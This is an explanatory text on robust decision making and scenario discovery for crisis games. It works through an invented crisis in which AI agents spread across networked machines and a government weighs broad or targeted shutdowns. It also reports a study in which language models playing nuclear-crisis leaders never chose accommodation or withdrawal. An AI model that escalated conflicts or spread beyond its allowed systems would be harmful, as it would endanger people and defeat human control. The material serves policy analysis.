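The organizers of the invented AI crisis could start by listing the player decisions that changed what happened next. For each decision, they would write the player's reason as an if-then rule, along with an alternative rule that would have produced the same move.

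| Decision point in the invented game | What the player did | Rule from the player's reason | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister receives an unconfirmed report | Waited | If the report is unconfirmed, wait up to 24 hours | If a shutdown would hit hospitals, wait |
| A firm receives a shutdown order | Refused | If no court has approved the order, refuse | If nobody will cover the firm's losses, refuse |
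| A firm sees a competitor stalling | Stalled | If too few competitors have joined, wait | If the agents have not reached the firm's own machines, wait |
| A hospital loses service | Reversed the order | If any hospital loses service, reverse the order | If the press reports the failure, reverse the order |

The rival rules are necessary because different rules can produce the same move. Both rules fit the firm's refusal in the play, but in a future where a judge approves the order within an hour, the firm complies under the first rule and not under the second. The player's explanation is a reason to prefer one rule, but it may be wrong, so the model should run with both.

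Davis used rival models of a single person in this way. In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, Davis (2010) recalls that he and a colleague built alternative models of Saddam Hussein when US intelligence was so confident in its own view that it dismissed the possibility of an invasion of Kuwait. One of the models turned out to be right about both the invasion and Saddam's later behavior. One of several models may fit by luck, though, and Davis says the purpose was to encourage strategies that hedge, not to find the correct model of Saddam.

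The third row of the table gives enough information to build a small model. In the invented crisis, five firms run the networks, and each will join the shutdown once a certain number of the others have joined. This number, the firm's threshold, can be anything from 0 to 4. There are 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations of thresholds, and a laptop can run them all almost instantly. The resulting counts, which are not probabilities, are 1,296 combinations in which all five firms eventually join, 1,024 in which none joins, and 805 in which only some join.

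If the five firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, they join one after another. If the first firm's threshold rises from 0 to 1, nobody joins, although the other four firms have not changed. An observer who saw one play of each might conclude that the first set of firms was much more public-spirited than the second.

Even full cooperation can come too late. Suppose that each firm needs two hours to confirm that another has joined, and that the sweep can start only when all five are in. Four confirmations in sequence take eight hours. If the agents occupy 40 machines when the order goes out and the number doubles every six hours, they will occupy about 101 by the time the fifth firm joins, but the sweep can handle only 100.

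The government might try to break a deadlock by guaranteeing one firm's losses, so that this firm joins at once. In the 1,024 combinations where nobody would otherwise join, compensating the most reluctant firm brings in all five 671 times, while compensating the most willing firm, which needs the least persuading, does so only 256 times. With thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, for example, a payment to the most willing firm brings in nobody else, because every other firm is waiting for at least two to join. A payment to one of the most reluctant firms brings in the most willing firm, which would follow any other, and the rest then join one by one.

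This result is worth testing with players. The organizers could assign five new teams to play the firms, announce that the government has compensated the firm that resisted longest, and see whether the others follow. They might, but one team might well ask why the holdout gets the money and start holding out for its own payment. The model doesn't allow for this, because a firm's threshold stays the same when another firm is paid. If a team did this, the designer would add a rule for firms that bargain, run the combinations again, and probably find that paying the most reluctant firm looks much less attractive.

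A computer search can find possibilities that people have missed, but it won't always. Davis describes a study in which he, Bankes and Michael Egner built a simulation from a human brainstorming exercise. They added a random element that occasionally made actions have the opposite of their expected effect, then generated a massive number of futures. Davis concluded that creative analysts had already foreseen most of the important possibilities, but that the computer had revealed "a valuable few". In a separate study of military options, a program that generated combinations "mindlessly" found important options that he and his colleagues had overlooked. In a review of RAND's work on planning under uncertainty, Davis (2012) argued that analysts need both human work, such as gaming, and computation at every stage, from finding the range of possibilities to choosing a strategy.

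### Testing a model of the AGI race

A model can give a game designer something to test even if it was not built from play. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model of two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk, without knowing the other's choice. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI.

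The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents catastrophic risks such as uncontrolled AGI or instability between great powers.

If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. By accelerating, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating is therefore better when

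(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the advantage of being first. If the rival accelerates, both countries will incur c whatever the first country does, so c drops out of the comparison. Accelerating is then better whenever A is greater than B.

With invented values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left side is 12. If c is 5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and can expect 65 each, although they could have had 70 each at the baseline pace. If c is 20, neither country gains by being the only one to accelerate, so both can stay at the baseline pace. But if each expects the other to accelerate, both will do so and can expect only 50 each. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game and argue that countries would need ways to verify each other's pace.

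In another version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and meanwhile earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if the baseline pace yields high returns. The threat of punishment can also sustain cooperation. In one strategy the RAND team analyzes, both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

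The inequality covers every value of A, B, c and x in the one-round version, so analysts can explore it without thousands of runs. They still need to know whether people would behave as the model assumes. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge many of the model's simplifications and suggest changing them in future work. A human game could test some of these simplifications.

| Assumption in the model | What a human game could test |
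|---|---|
| Both countries see the benefits and risks alike | Whether teams with the same briefing privately give similar estimates |
| A country chooses only its pace | Whether teams invent other moves, such as offering inspections or sabotaging the rival |
| Governments guide the pace of development | Whether teams playing AI companies follow the government's choice |
| Countries choose at the same time | Whether teams wait to see what the rival does |
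| In the punishment strategy, acceleration is permanent | Whether teams return to the baseline pace after a rival apologizes or slows down |
| Acceleration improves the chance of being first | Nothing, because the organizers set this chance |
| Acceleration creates a shared catastrophic risk | Nothing, because the organizers set this risk |

Shared perceptions are the most important of these to test. Suppose, with the same invented values, that one country thinks c is 5 and the other thinks it is 20. The first will accelerate whatever its rival does. If the second realizes this, it will accelerate too, even though it would have preferred that both hold back. A game could not show whose estimate was right, but it could show how far apart informed people's estimates are after they read the same evidence, and analysts could put that spread into the model.

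Abraham and colleagues call their model mathematically neutral. The algebra favors neither pace, but limiting each country to two choices is a judgment, and inventive players might quickly find choices that the model leaves out.

### Language models as players

Language models can now play every role in a game without anyone writing rules for how they act. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. They played 21 games over 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. The results depended heavily on which model played. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 when there was no deadline, and lost all three when there was one. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. A thousand more plays by one of these models would measure its habits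 more precisely but would not show whether a human leader would back down.

Payne considers such simulations a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Language models are also harder to inspect than RAND's Ivans. An analyst could read and change an Ivan's rules, but nobody wrote a rule that kept Payne's language models from withdrawing, so an analyst can't remove one. In the invented crisis, the organizers could have several language models play the five firms overnight and collect any reasons for stalling that no human player had given. They could then ask company lawyers which of those reasons they would act on.

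## Finding where strategies fail and comparing them

Someone has to use the losses to judge the strategies, whether those losses come from human play, fixed rules or a computer model. In the invented AI crisis, the choice is between an immediate broad shutdown (A), a targeted shutdown once engineers know the cause (B), and an immediate targeted shutdown under agreements with the firms (C). The table gives an invented loss for each strategy in each future. Each loss is the damage from the AI agents plus the damage from the shutdown, measured in points.

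| Future | Spread | Cause identified | Firms cooperate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | Within a day | Yes | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | Slow | Within a day | No | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | Slow | After a week | Yes | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | Slow | After a week | No | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 5 | Fast | Within a day | Yes | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| 6 | Fast | Within a day | No | 55 | 50 | 70 |
| 7 | Fast | After a week | Yes | 55 | 90 | 30 |
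| 8 | Fast | After a week | No | 55 | 95 | 75 |

No strategy is best in every future. B has the lowest loss in four futures, C in three, and A only in future 8, where everything goes wrong.

### Worst case, regret and meeting a target

Write L(s, f) for the loss that strategy s suffers in future f. The simplest measure looks only at each strategy's worst result:

worst-case loss of s = the largest value of L(s, f) across all futures

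In the invented example, this measure favors A, which never loses more than 55 points. C can lose 75 and B can lose 95.

Regret compares a strategy with the best one available in the same future:

regret of s in f = L(s, f) − the smallest loss that any available strategy suffers in f

In future 7, B loses 90 points and C loses 30, so B has a regret of 60 there and C has none. A cautious decision maker picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which is C. Its largest regret is 25, in future 2.

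A third approach sets a target, t, and counts how often a strategy meets it:

share of futures meeting the target = number of futures in which L(s, f) ≤ t ÷ number of futures

With a target of 40 points, B does best because it meets the target in five of the eight futures.

| Measure | A | B | C | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | 55 | 95 | 75 | A |
| Largest regret | 40 | 60 | 25 | C |
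| Futures with a loss of 40 or less | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | B |

A report on the invented game could therefore recommend any of the three strategies as "the most robust" without changing a single loss.

### Choosing a measure is a judgment

The worst-case measure suits cases where a country could not recover from the worst loss, but it ignores all of a strategy's other results. A government that follows it accepts a loss of 50 points in future 1, where B would lose only 10, to limit the damage in future 8.

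Regret suits officials who expect an inquiry into what else they could have done, but it depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes cutting all of the country's international connections, which would lose 10 points in future 8 and 100 points in every other future. Nobody would choose this option, but adding it raises C's regret in future 8 from 20 to 65 and A's from 0 to 45. A then replaces C as the strategy with the smallest maximum regret. Organizers who use regret therefore have to recalculate it whenever a player invents a new strategy, even a bad one.

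The share of futures in which a strategy meets a target does not measure how badly it misses in the others. In the invented example, with a target of 40, B's loss of 95 counts the same as a loss of 41. The ranking can also depend on where the organizers set the target. B ranks first with a target of 40, C with a target of 35 or 45, and A with a target of 55.

Another old rule, which carries the name of the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes optimism and caution by giving a weight α, between 0 and 1, to a strategy's best result and the remaining weight to its worst:

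score of s = α × (smallest loss of s) + (1 − α) × (largest loss of s)

A lower score is better. In the invented example, A scores best if α is below 0.4, B if it is above about 0.67, and C in between. The rule shows how much optimism each choice requires, but nobody can look up the right amount.

Adding up the losses already requires a value judgment. Suppose that 45 points of A's loss in every future come from shutdown damage, such as closed businesses and delayed operations. A minister who counts this damage at half its value would put A's worst loss at 32.5 points, so A would meet the target of 40 in all eight futures. The parties to an AI crisis would probably disagree about how much weight to give this damage, so a report should show the two kinds of damage separately before combining them.

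Analysts who use RDM often choose the measure with the decision makers when they frame the problem, since no measure is best in all circumstances. They also combine measures, for example by counting the futures in which a strategy's regret stays below a limit. This still compares the strategy with the other options, but prevents one extreme future from determining the result. With a limit of 20 points, C succeeds in seven of the invented futures, B in six and A in three.

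How much a strategy wins by can be more informative than how many futures it wins. An early RAND study of climate policy compared a carbon tax alone with a tax combined with technology subsidies, across 1,611 futures. The combination had little regret in the futures where the tax alone was better, but the tax alone had a lot of regret where the combination was better. The invented strategies B and C show a similar pattern. Each beats the other in four futures, but B never wins by more than 25 points, while C wins future 7 by 60.

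Organizers should choose their measures and targets before they see any results, so that nobody can pick the ones that make a favorite plan look good. If they add a measure later, they should say so. Mengesha and colleagues ranked capabilities under several decision rules for a similar reason, and a game report can likewise show whether its recommendation changes under a different measure.

### Scenario discovery, coverage and density

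Analysts use scenario discovery to find the conditions under which the government's preferred strategy would fail, which a ranking of strategies does not show. A scenario here is a set of conditions, not the written situation that players receive. RAND used this method to find the three conditions that together made the water agency's plan fail. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) presents it as a way to help decision makers design hedges. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied an early version to water management in California. Groves and Lempert wanted policy debates to use the scenarios that mattered most to the choice, and found them by statistical analysis of many computer runs.

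Two numbers describe how well a set of conditions accounts for the failures:

coverage = failures that meet the conditions ÷ all failures

density = failures that meet the conditions ÷ all cases that meet the conditions

Conditions with low coverage miss many failures, while those with low density include many successes, which are false alarms. With failure defined as a loss above 40 points, the invented example gives these results.

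| Strategy | Conditions | Futures that meet them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Firms do not cooperate | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 100% | 100% |
| B | Fast spread | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 100% | 75% |
| B | Fast spread and late identification | 7, 8 | 67% | 100% |
| B | Fast spread and no cooperation | 6, 8 | 67% | 100% |

C fails exactly when the firms do not cooperate, whatever the speed of spread or the time needed to find the cause. B's failures are harder to describe. Fast spread covers all three, but it also covers future 5, where B just meets the target. Adding late identification as a second condition excludes future 5 but also excludes the failure in future 6. A fails in every future, so no conditions separate failure from success, and the government learns only that A cannot meet this target.

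The last two rows of the table have the same coverage and density, but their failures differ in severity. B loses an average of 92.5 points when fast spread is combined with late identification, and 72.5 when it is combined with no cooperation. Sorting outcomes into success and failure discards this difference, so analysts should check the size of the losses before deciding which conditions to plan for.

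The conditions under which a strategy fails also depend on how failure is defined. C loses 45 points in futures 2 and 4, just above the target. If the government would accept a loss of 45, C fails only when spread is fast and firms do not cooperate, and slow agents no longer make it fail.

### How PRIM searches for the conditions

These patterns are easy to find in a table of eight futures, but not in thousands of runs with dozens of uncertain factors. The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that searches for conditions where failures are concentrated. As Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) explain in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, PRIM starts with a "box" that contains every case. It lists all the small slices it could cut away along a single factor, removes the one whose removal most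 raises the share of failures among the remaining cases, and repeats this on the smaller box. A slice is either one category of a categorical factor, such as cooperation, or a thin band from the top or bottom of a numerical factor's range.

For strategy B in the invented example, the first box contains all eight futures and three failures, so its density is 37.5 percent. PRIM can remove either setting of each of the three factors, so it has six possible cuts. It removes slow spread because that raises the density most, to 75 percent, leaving three failures in four futures. Removing early identification or cooperation would give only 50 percent, and the other three cuts would give 25 percent or less. In the next round, removing either early identification or cooperation raises the density to 100 percent, which produces the tie in the table.

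The algorithm is called patient because it narrows the box in small steps, which is easiest to see with a numerical factor. In the simple model from the invented example, a sweep after 24 hours of verification failed if the number of infected machines doubled in less than about 7.2 hours. Suppose an analyst runs this model with doubling times spread evenly between 3 and 24 hours, and PRIM removes a tenth of the remaining runs at each step. About 20 percent of the runs fail. PRIM removes the runs with the longest doubling times at each step, and after 15 cuts the box covers doubling times from 3 to about 7.3 hours. It contains every failure, and about 98 percent of the runs in it fail. One more cut raises the density to 100 percent but lowers the upper limit to about 6.9 hours and the coverage to about 92 percent. The analyst sees the whole series of boxes and chooses where to stop.

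Small cuts matter because a greedy first step can discard failures that no later step recovers. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen illustrate this with 110 cases, of which 30 are of interest. If PRIM picks the cut that leaves the highest density of cases of interest, it removes an entire category, including five of those cases. If it instead divides the gain in density by the number of cases removed, it cuts only a thin slice from the numerical factor's range. This correction matters for AI crisis models, which are likely to mix categories, such as whether a firm cooperates, with numbers, such as hours of delay.

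Besides coverage and density, analysts want conditions that people can understand, which they often judge roughly by the number of factors involved. These three aims can conflict badly. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to a software package for exploratory modeling, repeats an analysis of a proposal for the United States to get a quarter of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. The analysts wanted to know when this would cost too much. Of 882 runs, 89 were failures. The first box PRIM found contained 45 runs, all failures, so its density was 100 percent, but it left out almost half of the failures. It also restricted six of the nine uncertain factors, which is too many for most people to keep in mind.

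RAND's study of terrorism insurance produced a much simpler answer. Lempert and colleagues report that two of its 17 factors best separated the cases where the federal guarantee saved taxpayers money from those where it did not. One was the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, about twice those of September 11, and the other was the share of uninsured losses Congress would pay. Members of Congress who disagreed about both factors could still see on a single chart what they would have to believe to oppose the guarantee.

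PRIM can also overfit, which means finding conditions that fit only the particular runs it was given. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists this among the method's drawbacks and describes two checks. Analysts can repeat the search on different samples of the runs and see which factors recur. They can also test whether chance could easily have produced the extra density that each condition adds to a box, and reject boxes that fail the test.

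### What a few plays reveal

Suppose the organizers of the invented game can run only four plays, assign strategy C to every group, and adjudicate by fixed rules that produce the losses in the table. If they play futures 1, 4, 6 and 7, C loses 20, 45, 70 and 30 points. It meets the target in both plays where the firms cooperate and fails in both plays where they do not, so the organizers can see its weakness. If they play future 7 four times, C loses 30 points each time, and they never see it fail. They might accurately report that four groups tested C in a severe crisis, with fast spread and a late diagnosis.

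Playing different futures protects against this mistake even when they are chosen crudely. Of the 70 ways to pick four different futures, only one (futures 1, 3, 5 and 7) completely hides C's weakness.

Four plays can still make a strategy's failures look simpler than they are. If the organizers assign strategy B in futures 1, 4, 6 and 7, it fails in both futures with fast spread and in neither of the others. "Fast spread" then seems to explain the failures, with coverage and density of 100 percent. Across all eight futures, its density is only 75 percent, because B copes with fast spread in future 5, which nobody played, where engineers find the cause quickly and the firms cooperate.

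Overfitting is also more likely with so few plays. Suppose two plays out of four fail, and the organizers look for an explanation among ten incidental features, such as whether a group included a former minister or met in the morning. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent in any play, the chance that at least one of them perfectly separates the failures from the successes is about 74 percent. With eight plays, four of them failures, it falls to about 8 percent. Similarly, non-cooperation would not pass the statistical test for PRIM's conditions as the cause of C's failures after only four plays, because when half of all plays fail, any two plays will both be failures about a quarter of the time.

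Organizers can deal with this by treating the pattern as a prediction and choosing the next play to test it. After futures 1, 4, 6 and 7, C's failures fit two explanations. Either C fails whenever firms do not cooperate, or it fails whenever exactly one of the other two factors is unfavorable. The second explanation sounds odd, but the four plays do not rule it out. In future 2, the only difficulty is that firms do not cooperate, so the first explanation predicts that C fails and the second predicts that it succeeds. A fifth play in that future would therefore be more useful than repeating any of the first four. C fails in future 2, so the play would support the first explanation.

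This example is neat only because fixed rules determine its invented losses. In a real game, a talented group might rescue C even when the firms refuse, so the organizers would still have to repeat some futures with different groups.

### Adding a warning sign and a fallback

The government could respond to C's weakness with what planners call a shaping action, such as promising to cover the firms' losses to make them more likely to cooperate. It could also take a hedging action, which prepares for the firms to refuse. Hedging often leads to an adaptive strategy, which starts with certain actions, monitors a warning sign, and switches to a fallback if the sign crosses a threshold set in advance.

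In the first revision of C, the government orders the targeted shutdown immediately, checks after six hours whether every firm has acted, and orders a broad shutdown if any has not. We assume that the delay adds 5 points to the loss A would have had.

This revision limits the damage in the fast futures but is too drastic in the slow ones. In future 2, the agents spread slowly and engineers find the cause within a day, so a broad shutdown does far more harm than waiting. The second revision therefore adds the speed of spread as a warning sign. If a firm has not acted after six hours and the agents are spreading fast, the government orders a broad shutdown. If they are spreading slowly, it waits for the engineers, as in strategy B, and the delay again adds 5 points.

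| Result in the invented example | C | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in future 2 | 45 | 55 | 25 |
| Loss in future 4 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Loss in future 6 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Loss in future 8 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Worst-case loss | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Largest regret | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Futures with a loss of 40 or less | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

When the firms cooperate, neither revision uses its fallback, so their losses equal C's. The first revision improves the worst case but increases the largest regret, which shows that a fallback can make a strategy worse by the government's own measure. The second revision improves on C by all three measures. It also matches B's share of futures and has by far the smallest regret, but A still has a slightly better worst case.

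These improvements depend on the invented penalty for the delay. If the penalty is d points instead of 5, the second revision has a worst-case loss of 55 + d, and its largest regret is 10 or 5 + d, whichever is greater. Both are lower than C's as long as d is less than 20. The government therefore needs only good reason to think the penalty for waiting six hours is below 20 points, not a precise estimate of it.

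The calculation also assumes that the warning signs are accurate. If a firm acts on time in future 7 but its confirmation arrives late, the government will order an unnecessary broad shutdown and lose 60 points instead of 30. Waiting longer would cause fewer false alarms but give the agents more time when the firms really are refusing.

People may also fail to follow the plan. In the table, the strategy switches at exactly six hours, but a minister might accept a firm's assurance that it is nearly finished, or hesitate to order a broad shutdown after announcing a targeted one. Firms that know about the fallback might cooperate to avoid a shutdown that hurts them more, or stall because they expect the government to take responsibility. Human play is well suited to testing these reactions. The organizers should run the revised strategy in futures 6 and 8, where the broad shutdown matters most,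 and record when players first notice the warning sign and when they act on it. They should also run it in future 2 to see whether players will wait when they have just watched a firm refuse.

Published scenarios for the next round can come from the same analysis. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* bases narrative scenarios on the clusters of futures in which a strategy is vulnerable. A game designer can likewise write the next crisis around a known weakness of the plan, and can then explain to players why they face that crisis instead of a more dramatic one.

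### Planning for drought on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people in the southwestern United States. In 2010, the seven states that share the river and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which helps manage it, began studying whether the river could meet the states' needs over the next 50 years. The Bureau first had RAND evaluate RDM for use in the study, then used the method to find the river system's vulnerabilities and compare ways of responding to them.

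The analysts combined many possible river flow patterns with six demand scenarios and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. The Bureau's existing planning model simulated the river month by month from 2012 to 2060 in each future. One of the main goals was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery showed that current management was likely to miss the goals for the lower river if the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so planners could not dismiss them as a product of climate models.

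The participants then assembled four packages of measures, including desalination, water reuse and conservation on farms and in cities. In the simulations, a manager started the next measure on a ranked list whenever the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years fell below set thresholds, rather than on a fixed date. The package with the most options could prevent the most shortages, but it risked the highest costs and included measures that some participants might not accept. Another package contained only the measures common to two rival approaches, one focused on reliability and the other on the environment. It limited costs but offered less protection.

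Follow-up work by Bloom, a RAND researcher, varied the thresholds and compared the adaptive strategies with two fixed ones, carrying on as before and taking every measure regardless of conditions. Carrying on caused the most regret in dry futures, and taking every measure caused the most in wet ones. The adaptive strategies did better across the range of futures, but they still invested too little in some of the driest and too much in some of the wettest, because past flows are an imperfect guide to future ones. The invented government could likewise do too little or too much, because its six-hour check would be an imperfect guide to what happens later.

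After the analysis, the states and the Bureau went on to develop the measures with the least regret, though nobody knows which measures they would have chosen without the analysis. The study also found many futures in which none of the packages was sufficient, which suggested more drastic changes, such as new ways of pricing water. Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, later cited the drought's unexpected severity and length as evidence that planners in the basin still face deep uncertainty.

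An AI crisis team could monitor signs, set thresholds and rank measures as the study did, with very little computing. Running simulations like the study's 23,508 would require a model that the participants accepted.

### Games without numerical outcomes

Few crisis games score losses in points. An umpire might just rank the outcomes or describe them in words such as "contained at high cost". The measures differ in how useful they are when outcomes are recorded this way.

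| Method | What the organizers need to know |
|---|---|
| Share of futures meeting a target | Whether each outcome is acceptable |
| Scenario discovery | Whether each outcome is acceptable, in enough cases to show a pattern |
| Worst-case comparison | How all the outcomes rank against each other |
| Regret | How much worse one outcome is than another |

Calculating regret requires the sizes of the losses, not just their order. If the organizers of the invented game square every loss in the table, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. But the largest regret is now 2,400 for A and 2,600 for C, so A replaces C as the best choice. If a game only ranks its outcomes, its organizers cannot tell which of these results is right and should not claim to have found the strategy with the least regret.

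Scenario discovery requires much less, only a label for each outcome, which a panel of judges can supply. The judges should agree on what counts as failure before the first play and label the outcomes separately, preferably from written accounts that do not reveal which result the organizers hoped for. If they disagree, the organizers can repeat the analysis with each set of labels. When there are few cases, as in the invented example, one disputed label can change the explanation for a strategy's failures. If one judge considers B's result in future 4 a failure, although it just meets the target, the coverage of "fast spread" drops from 100 to 75 percent.

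Organizers may also want more than two labels, and Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen adapted PRIM for this. Until then, analysts usually ran a separate search for each type of outcome, which could produce overlapping conditions that pointed to two different outcomes at once. The adapted method looks for conditions that make the outcomes as uniform as possible, using a measure called Gini impurity:

impurity = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of each type of outcome

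Impurity is zero if every outcome in a box is of the same type. Suppose the judges of the invented game call B's outcome "contained" in futures 1 to 5, "contained at high cost" in future 6 and "lost" in futures 7 and 8. The impurity of all eight futures together is about 0.53. It is zero for slow spread, where the crisis is always contained, and for fast spread with late identification, where control is always lost. With a handful of plays, people can sort the outcomes this way by hand, and the formula mainly helps them compare possible groupings by the same standard.

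Smithson and Ben-Haim (2015) argue in *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math* that qualitative insights from decision theory are still useful for problems too uncertain and complicated for any realistic mathematical model. One such insight is the idea behind info-gap robustness, which is to judge a strategy by how wrong the planners' understanding can be before the strategy's result becomes unacceptable. A group can apply this idea with only a list of assumptions and a judgment of which outcomes it could accept.

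Suppose the officials in the invented example expect future 1, where all three factors are favorable. B still meets the target if they are wrong about any one factor, but it can fail if they are wrong about two. C fails if they are wrong only about cooperation, and A fails even if they are right about everything. If they expect future 7 instead, B fails even if they are right, while C succeeds even if they are wrong about both speed and diagnosis. The results depend on which future they expect, so officials with different expectations should each work through the comparison.

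Smithson and Ben-Haim also propose choosing adaptable strategies as a substitute for measuring robustness directly. In a game, organizers could pause at each major decision and ask players which options would still be open a day later. If a broad shutdown would take an hour to reverse but a hospital could not recover its lost records, the comparison should include that difference even if nobody can quantify it.

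## Whether robustness removes the need for probabilities

Critics say that counting the futures in which a strategy meets its target hides a judgment about which futures are likely rather than avoiding it. Somebody has to decide how wide each range should be and how finely to divide it, and the count then gives every resulting future the same weight.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend "robust satisficing", which means looking for the option that gives a good-enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances, instead of the one with the highest expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine this norm as users of RDM apply it. They ask whether it seems sensible only because people tacitly rely on probabilities, which deep uncertainty should rule out. The word "widest" raises this question because nobody can say which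 of two sets of futures is wider without a way to measure them.

### Splitting one future into two

Suppose the organizers of the invented game play only futures 1, 4, 6 and 7. With a target of 40 points, the targeted shutdown after diagnosis (B) succeeds in futures 1 and 4, and the immediate targeted shutdown (C) succeeds in futures 1 and 7, so they tie. An expert then points out that future 7 covers two situations, because the agents could have started in a bank or a university. The organizers split it into two futures with identical losses, and C moves ahead. If they had split future 4 instead, B would have moved ahead.

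| Measure in the invented example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, original four futures | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Successes, future 7 split | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Successes, future 4 split | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Worst-case loss, all three versions | 55 | 90 | 70 |
| Largest regret, all three versions | 40 | 60 | 20 |

Across all eight futures, B succeeds in five and C in four. Splitting future 7 once produces a tie, and splitting it again puts C ahead.

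Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared decision criteria by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom, called "column duplication" in TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), is that adding a copy of a future already in the table should not change the recommended strategy. Counting the futures in which a strategy succeeds violates this axiom, while worst-case loss and largest regret satisfy it because a copy cannot be worse than the original.

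Under another axiom in the same slides, adding the same amount to every strategy's result in one future should not change the choice. The worst-case measure violates this axiom. Suppose a power cut adds 50 points to every loss in future 1 of the full invented table. No strategy can avoid this damage, but it raises the worst case of the broad shutdown (A) from 55 to 100 and moves A from first place to last.

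Splitting a future also rarely produces exact copies. Suppose future 8 combines a mild version in which A loses 30 points and a severe one in which A loses 80, while C loses 75 in both. A's worst case is now 80, so C ranks first. The worst-case measure needs no weights, but it depends on how hard the organizers looked for bad cases.

The choice of range and unit can matter even more. In the simple invented model, verifying first fails if the number of machines doubles in less than about 7.2 hours. An analyst who spreads the runs evenly over a range of doubling times would get very different results from different ranges.

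| Range of the runs in the invented model | Share that fail |
|---|---|
| Doubling times of 3 to 24 hours | 20% |
| Doubling times of 3 to 12 hours | 47% |
| Doubling times of 3 to 48 hours | 9% |
| 1 to 8 doublings a day | 67% |

The first and last rows cover the same speeds and differ only in their units, since one doubling a day is a doubling time of 24 hours and eight a day is a doubling time of 3 hours.

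This objection applies to RDM. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that experts use their judgment to set the limits for each factor, and that a factor with wider limits is more likely to appear among the conditions that explain a strategy's failures.

### How likely failure would have to be

Defenders of RDM can reply that the count doesn't settle the choice. Analysts leave the weights open until they have found the conditions for failure. People can then ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change the choice.

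Helgeson illustrates the idea with a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The analysts defined success as a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any year. They then worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall under which the existing reservoirs would miss this target. Climate scientists would only have to judge how likely those conditions are, which is much easier than forecasting the region's climate in detail.

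The same calculation works for the invented crisis. Suppose the government knows that the agents are spreading fast and that engineers will need a week, so it is in future 7 or 8. A loses 55 points in both. C loses 30 if the firms cooperate and 75 if they refuse, and B is worse than C either way. If p is the chance that the firms refuse, C has a lower expected loss than A when

30(1 − p) + 75p < 55

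which means that p must be below 25/45, or about 56 percent. An official who puts the chance of refusal at 10 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent can both support C without settling their disagreement.

If the government must commit before it knows the speed of spread or the time needed for diagnosis, the threshold also depends on the weights given to those two factors. With equal weights on the possibilities for both, C has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of refusal is below about 71 percent. If fast spread has only one chance in five, that limit falls to about 38 percent. A report should therefore give the threshold under several sets of weights.

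Failure conditions from real studies are also less clear-cut than those in the invented example. Groves and Lempert's water study varied 16 uncertain inputs over 500 runs and found two sets of conditions under which the leading plan tended to fail. As Helgeson recounts, 39 percent of the runs in one of these sets, called "Rapid Growth", still met the goal. If an expert gives Rapid Growth a 30 percent chance, multiplying that by the 61 percent of its runs that failed gives about an 18 percent chance that the plan fails in that way. But this calculation assumes that all the runs within the set are equally likely, which reintroduces hidden weights on a smaller scale.

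### The odds that a decision implies

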